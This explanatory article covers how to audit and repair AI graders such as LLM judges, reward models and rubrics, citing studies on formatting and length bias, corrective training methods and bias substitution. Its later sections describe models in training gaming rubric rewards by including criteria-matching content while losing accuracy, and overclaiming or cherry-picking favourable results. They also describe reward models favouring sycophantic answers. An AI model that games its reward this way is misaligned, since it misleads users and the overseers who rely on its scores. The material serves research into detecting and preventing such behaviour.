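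But the checker can be biased too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown of the five judges in Soumik's study. If attractive formatting led it to choose the worse answer, the filter would have discarded a pair that was a good test of this bias. Only 304 of the 500 formatting pairs survived the filter. Nobody knows how many of the other 196 were good tests, so the benchmark may underestimate bias in graders that have the same preferences as the checker.

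The researchers compared two checkers from different model families on a related set of training data and found that they agreed on 83.7% of pairs. This is only partly reassuring, since both models could share a preference for formatting. Two PhD students also examined 100 of the rewritten test pairs that had passed the filter, and found that the better answer was still better in 97. This is evidence that the filter kept good pairs, but an auditor should also have people examine a sample of the pairs it discarded.

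*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of AI judges for edited images, recommends having people rate both versions on the grader's rubric. Without such ratings, an auditor can't tell a biased penalty from one the edited version deserves.

### A statistical test for reward models

Reward models have no fixed scale, so a tolerance of 0.10 points may be large for one model and tiny for another. Zang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how confidently a model prefers the better of two answers, using the same formula as in training. If an edit to both answers reduces the better one's lead from 2 points to 1, the confidence falls from 88% to 73%. The model still chooses the better answer, so a count of correct choices would not show the change.

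Their test records the loss of confidence for each pair and checks whether the average loss could be due to chance. If the edit has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be a gain as a loss. A computer can therefore flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in $c$ of $B$ random versions, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. For example, 4 out of 9,999 gives a p-value of 0.0005.

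A tiny effect can be statistically significant in a large audit, so the researchers also require the effect size to exceed a margin the user chooses. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the worked test for headings, it would be $0.19/0.6 \approx 0.32$.

Of 26 reward models tested with ten kinds of edit, 22 had a significant loss of confidence on ordinary chat questions after at least one edit. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the answers caused the most trouble, though some of the loss may be justified, because a synonym or a translation can alter a claim. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code.

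This test has two problems when used for a "must not move" rule. It detects only losses of confidence, so it would not flag a model whose confidence rises after an edit. A model also passes unless there is significant evidence against it, so a faulty grader can pass a small audit. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerance solves both problems.

Longer lists also make false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a faultless grader has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the faults an audit reports.

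The test results also predicted how well ten reward models worked as training signals under similar edits, with a correlation of −0.881 between measured risk and later performance. A strong correlation was more likely because the researchers had chosen five models with low risk and five with high risk. A model in training can also still find features that no audit included.

### Which prompts and strategies helped

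Soumik compared nine ways of running an LLM judge, including a minimal prompt as the baseline. In the most successful, the judge reasoned step by step and scored the answers on a rubric, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public collection of answer pairs with human preferences, this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 71.0%, and Llama 3.3's from 65.0% to 69.5%. Agreement barely changed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding only a rubric had little effect, with results between one point worse and about two points better.

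But better agreement with people did not always come with less bias:

| Judge and prompt | Agreement with people | Preference for markdown | Preference for padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, minimal | 58.0% | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, combined strategy | 69.5% | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
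| Gemini 2.5 Pro, step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined strategy | 65.5% | 0.74 | 0.32 |

The combined strategy brought Claude's verdicts much closer to people's, but it slightly increased Claude's preference for markdown and turned its mild dislike of padding into a mild preference for it. Step-by-step reasoning reduced both judges' preference for markdown but didn't remove it. An auditor therefore has to repeat every test on the list after any change to the prompt, not just the test for the problem the change was meant to fix.

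Declaring a tie when the verdicts differ between the two orders can also lower accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of pairs where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% by turning some correct verdicts into ties. When the judge gives scores, averaging them over both orders avoids this loss.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen models with their built-in reasoning on and off. When the researchers made the worse answer wordier, the largest model kept its verdict 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without. Reasoning also raised its accuracy by about 10 points for less than twice the computation. On safety questions, however, a detailed rubric without reasoning reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without the rubric.

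Soumik recommends either telling judges to ignore formatting or converting all answers to the same format before judging. Such instructions did little to reduce sensitivity to presentation in the studies of conference papers and research ideas, so conversion is the safer choice for a merit score. The auditor should check the conversion too, because flattening a table can separate the numbers from the datasets they describe.

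## Training with the list, and what optimisation does to it

If an audit shows that a reward model breaks rules on the list, its developer can try to correct it. Researchers have done this by adding comparisons to the training data, removing a feature from the model's internal state, or changing how much each existing comparison counts. These repairs can make a grader follow its list much more closely. But developers usually use a reward model's scores to train another model, and that training can create new problems.

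### Adding comparisons that teach the rules

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, so a developer can turn most rules into pairs. If adding the true sentence about single runs must raise the merit score, the report with the sentence should win against the report without it. If headings must not move the score, the versions with and without them should tie. A "must not fall" rule has no matching label, because the edited version may win or tie. It would need a penalty that applies only when the score drops.

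Crome, a Google DeepMind method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trains on both wins and ties. It assumes that some attributes of an answer, such as factuality and relevance, determine its quality, while others, such as length and formatting, merely tend to accompany quality. If $C(A)$ stands for the attributes of answer $A$ that determine its quality, the true reward for answering question $Q$ is

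$$R^*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))$$

Length and formatting don't appear in the formula, so changing them alone can't change the true reward. The researchers also assume this relationship would hold with other annotators or writers, whereas the link between length and quality might not.

The method has five steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that determine quality.
2. The language model rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one of these attributes, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the winner.
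3. The developer attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. The developer keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones together.

The ties work because a long and a short answer about heart disease are equally useless to someone who asked about the height of the Great Pyramid. If the reward model scores the long one higher, relevance can't be the reason. For a gap of $\Delta$ between the two scores, the training penalty is

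$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart. The developer doesn't need to know which irrelevant features the model relies on, so this approach can also reduce the influence of features that nobody has listed.

The table shows how often three versions of a Gemma-2-9B reward model chose the better answer on RewardBench, a public benchmark. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

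| Kind of question | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Across six combinations of base model and training method, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. Crome did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations, and worse on hard chat in three.

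These figures measure how well the model recognises better answers, not whether it ignores presentation. On reWordBench, which tests the latter, a Crome model beat its rivals on 21 of 23 kinds of edit, none of which were in its training. Training on a different kind of tie, in which a language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content but keep its own style, gave even better results there. A developer who cares most about the "must not move" rules may therefore prefer these ties, provided someone checks that the content matches.

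The specifier should also write the list of attributes in step 1, instead of leaving it to a language model, because what belongs in $C(A)$ depends on what the score is for.

### Removing a feature from the model's internal state

A developer can also change a reward model without retraining it. Before the model outputs a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Fein and colleagues find a direction in this state that corresponds to one feature and delete it, a method they call probe nulling:

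1. Collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in the feature, such as a verbose and a concise correct solution to the same problem.
2. Average the internal states for the answers with the feature, and subtract the average for those without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction $p$.
3. For each new answer, subtract the part of its internal state $h$ that lies along $p$, and compute the score from what remains:

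$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the whole of that part goes.

Suppose the state has only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the score is their sum. A long wrong answer with state (3, 0) scores 3, so it beats a short correct answer with state (0, 2), which scores 2. Removing the length direction leaves (0, 0) and (0, 2), so the correct answer now wins.

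Removing a feature's direction works if the model represents the feature separately from quality. Length and hedging are separate enough for this to work. In the GSM8K length test, removing the length direction reduced the gap between concise and verbose solutions. The correction also worked on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark with more varied questions, where the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

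The repair ended the reward models' blanket preference for unhedged answers. Afterwards, they preferred the unhedged version when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when they had not.

A repair that is too strong can make a grader worse. In the test with labels for low, medium and high confidence, full removal raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's favoured label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much lowered it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, even full removal lowered the correlation, from 0.35 to 0.13.

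Probe nulling fails for sycophancy, which here means preferring answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself and added a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this bias only when it also reduced agreement with users who were right, or made something else worse. It is as if the two-number example had a single number that rises both when an answer is correct and when it agrees with the user, so deleting it removes the useful signal along with the bias. Such overlap would be unsurprising if users in the training data were often right.

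The repair slightly reduces accuracy even where it works. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers don't consider this a meaningful loss because they had set the limit at five points, but only about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. Probe nulling also can't apply a conditional rule, such as giving credit for headings in a long report but not in a short answer, because it removes the same direction from both.

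### Changing how much each comparison counts

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite an earlier finding that the longer answer wins in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. They tried to correct a reward model by reweighting its 74,508 training pairs.

They used RM-Bench to define the fault. This benchmark presents each answer as short text, detailed plain text or detailed markdown. A comparison is "easy" when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A model that relies on length and formatting does well on easy comparisons and badly on hard ones.

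To find out which training pairs were responsible, the researchers sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fitted the training data. If the copies that did better on a pair also tended to do better on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should help with hard comparisons. They measured this relationship for every pair and every group of comparisons. They then calculated the weights that should make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and trained a new model with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

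| Comparisons | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 points |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 points |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 points |

Most of the loss on easy comparisons was to be expected. All three groups use the same answers in different styles, so a grader that ignored style would be equally accurate on each. Before the repair, ignoring style would have meant about 71% on all three, 17 points below the model's actual score on easy comparisons. The new model still relies on style to some extent, since it scores 17 points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones, compared with 45 points higher before the repair. The result for matched styles shows that it hasn't become better at recognising correct answers.

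One part of the loss was real damage. Accuracy on easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for sensitive questions that deserve an answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The long answers had won for a good reason, but the calculation treated these pairs as examples of length bias and reduced their average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 cut the loss from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on hard comparisons. The main attraction of this method is that it lets researchers trace a side effect to particular training pairs.

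A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, almost eliminated the damage. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on hard comparisons and fell by only 5.6 on easy ones, but it fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. RM-Bench was used both to define the fault and to measure the repair, so the gains may be smaller on other tests. The measurements took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The resulting weights worked nearly as well or better for smaller and larger Gemma models, but they raised a Llama model's accuracy on hard comparisons by only 2.8 points.

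### How a bias can move

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a repaired reward. They took the score from a strong reward model and deducted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to discourage long answers. They did four training runs at each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
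| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change either way, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

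The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which a repair reduces the pull of one feature and the pressure to score highly shifts to another. Hedges add words and reward models tend to score them lower, so a length penalty adds to the pressure to drop them. The rise in confidence may therefore be partly a direct effect of brevity rather than a new way for the model to raise its score. The experiment also doesn't explain why accuracy fell so far, and it used one small model. But developers face the same practical problem whatever the mechanism, because the damage appeared in qualities that the penalty didn't target.

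### What a test on fixed answers can't show

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can always tell whether a bias has gone or just moved, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the collection.

The effect of a repair to the grader depends on the habits of the model being trained. A length penalty improves the reports of a model that pads them, but worsens those of a model whose reports are long because it states every limit. The grader gives any fixed set of reports the same scores whichever model is being trained, so the developer can't tell from those scores which kind of model they are about to train.

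The proof makes this exact with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the repair removes length. In the fixed collection, the three features are unrelated. Training pulls each model towards a higher reward but also back towards its original habits. Under these conditions, removing length changes the model's average confidence and quality by

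$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{LC}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality in the starting model's own writing, and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull back. The table shows four starting models with $\beta = 1$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | What happened |
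|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The repair worked |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality rose, but another feature moved too |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Another feature moved and quality fell |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The repair removed something useful |

Every test on the fixed collection gives the same result in all four rows. If the starting model's longer answers were less confident than its shorter ones, the penalty would raise confidence, as it did in the experiment.

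The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also requires that the fixed answers not come from the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and the developer knows $\beta$, the developer can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable when training makes the model write things it rarely wrote before.

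Auditing a grader on fixed reports is still worth doing because it can prove that the grader breaks a rule, though not that a repaired grader will train a better writer.

The researchers also re-tested a published correction for length bias. Across all questions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But users choose between answers to the same question, and in that comparison four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. Three of the four had a stronger length preference than before the correction. The correction also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when one of the models picked the best of many solutions to maths problems.

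In a survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, in either the original results or the re-tests. Another 12 found that models wrote or selected better answers, but did not report what happened to other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the answers that models wrote or selected. Some of these methods may work well, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

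### Testing what the trained model writes

The developer therefore has to look at new answers. A second theorem in the same paper shows that comparing models trained on the original and repaired rewards is enough, if the developer measures true quality and every feature that could have changed. A short training run is enough for a first check. Another check, which takes less compute, is to have a model write many answers and pick the one each version of the grader scores highest. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting models from two families.

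They also recommend reporting whether the repair stretched or compressed the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, so a ranking test can't detect it, but in training it has the same effect as halving the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour.

Suppose a developer removes the credit for headings from a reward model and trains a report writer on each version. The results below are invented.

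| Average per report | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Words | 310 | 305 |
| Claims stronger than the evidence | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| True and relevant limits stated | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Merit score from experts with the team's records | 5.4 | 4.9 |

After the repair, the writer uses headings as the developer wanted, but it overclaims more and states fewer limits. An audit that counted only headings and words would have missed both changes. The developer should fix how the grader responds to overclaims before using it. Even the full table can't show habits that nobody thought to count, so someone should also read a sample of the new reports.

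A developer can test this kind of monitoring in advance by planting a known bias in an LLM judge, since monitoring that misses a planted bias is unlikely to catch an unknown one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how to do this by giving a bonus whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. Because the researchers know which feature earns the bonus, they can see when a model in training starts to exploit it.

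### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

A developer who trains on rubric scores faces a similar problem, because a rubric can be incomplete even if the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. A language model awarded points for each criterion, and three stronger models checked the results.

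The weak grader gave many undeserved points. Late in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected the credit for 65% of the criteria on which the model being trained had just begun to earn it. With a strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

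Using the strong grader for medical training did not solve the whole problem. With the rubric, the three models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without it they chose the original model's on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for concision.

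The rubrics' weighting probably explains this. Criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, made up 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or a fault was absent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of checking criteria that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

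This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The judges without a rubric may also be biased, for example against long answers, so their verdicts don't directly measure quality. But the explanation fits how people write rubrics, since it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could mislead.

"Must fall" rules help correct this imbalance. For the report on methods A and B, a criterion such as "mentions limitations" rewards any sentence about limits. The specifier could replace it with three criteria: the report states how many times the team ran each method, it states no false limits, and none of its claims contradict the records. Separating them also makes it harder for a grader to give full credit to a report that meets only one.

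*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training, and contrasts this with Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. A developer can do both. But leaving out some criteria at random doesn't change what the others reward, so a rubric with 90% of its weight on presence will still mostly reward presence.

### Rulings that need replacing

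Even a correct ruling can stop working once a model trains on it. If a feature was only a sign of quality, it no longer indicates quality when every writer adopts it. A feature that directly helps readers can keep its value, but a trained model may produce a version that gets credit without helping them. The specifier should then change the condition for credit, as in these invented cases.

| Original ruling | What the trained model now does | New ruling |
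|---|---|---|
| Credit for putting the main result at the top | Opens with the dataset that most favours method A | Credit only if the opening gives the result over all the datasets |
| Credit for another team's results with the data attached | Attaches results that have nothing to do with the manager's choice | Credit only if the results bear on a claim in the report |

In both cases, the original ruling was reasonable for the reports people were writing at the time. Removing the credit altogether would be a mistake, because the manager still benefits from an honest opening and relevant evidence.

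A new ruling can fix one problem but shift the optimisation pressure to another feature. After each change, the auditor should therefore run the whole list again on newly written reports, including the entries that the grader passed last time. The specifier should also date each version of the list and have the new grader rescore a sample of older reports. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a rise in the average score comes from better reports or from changed rules.
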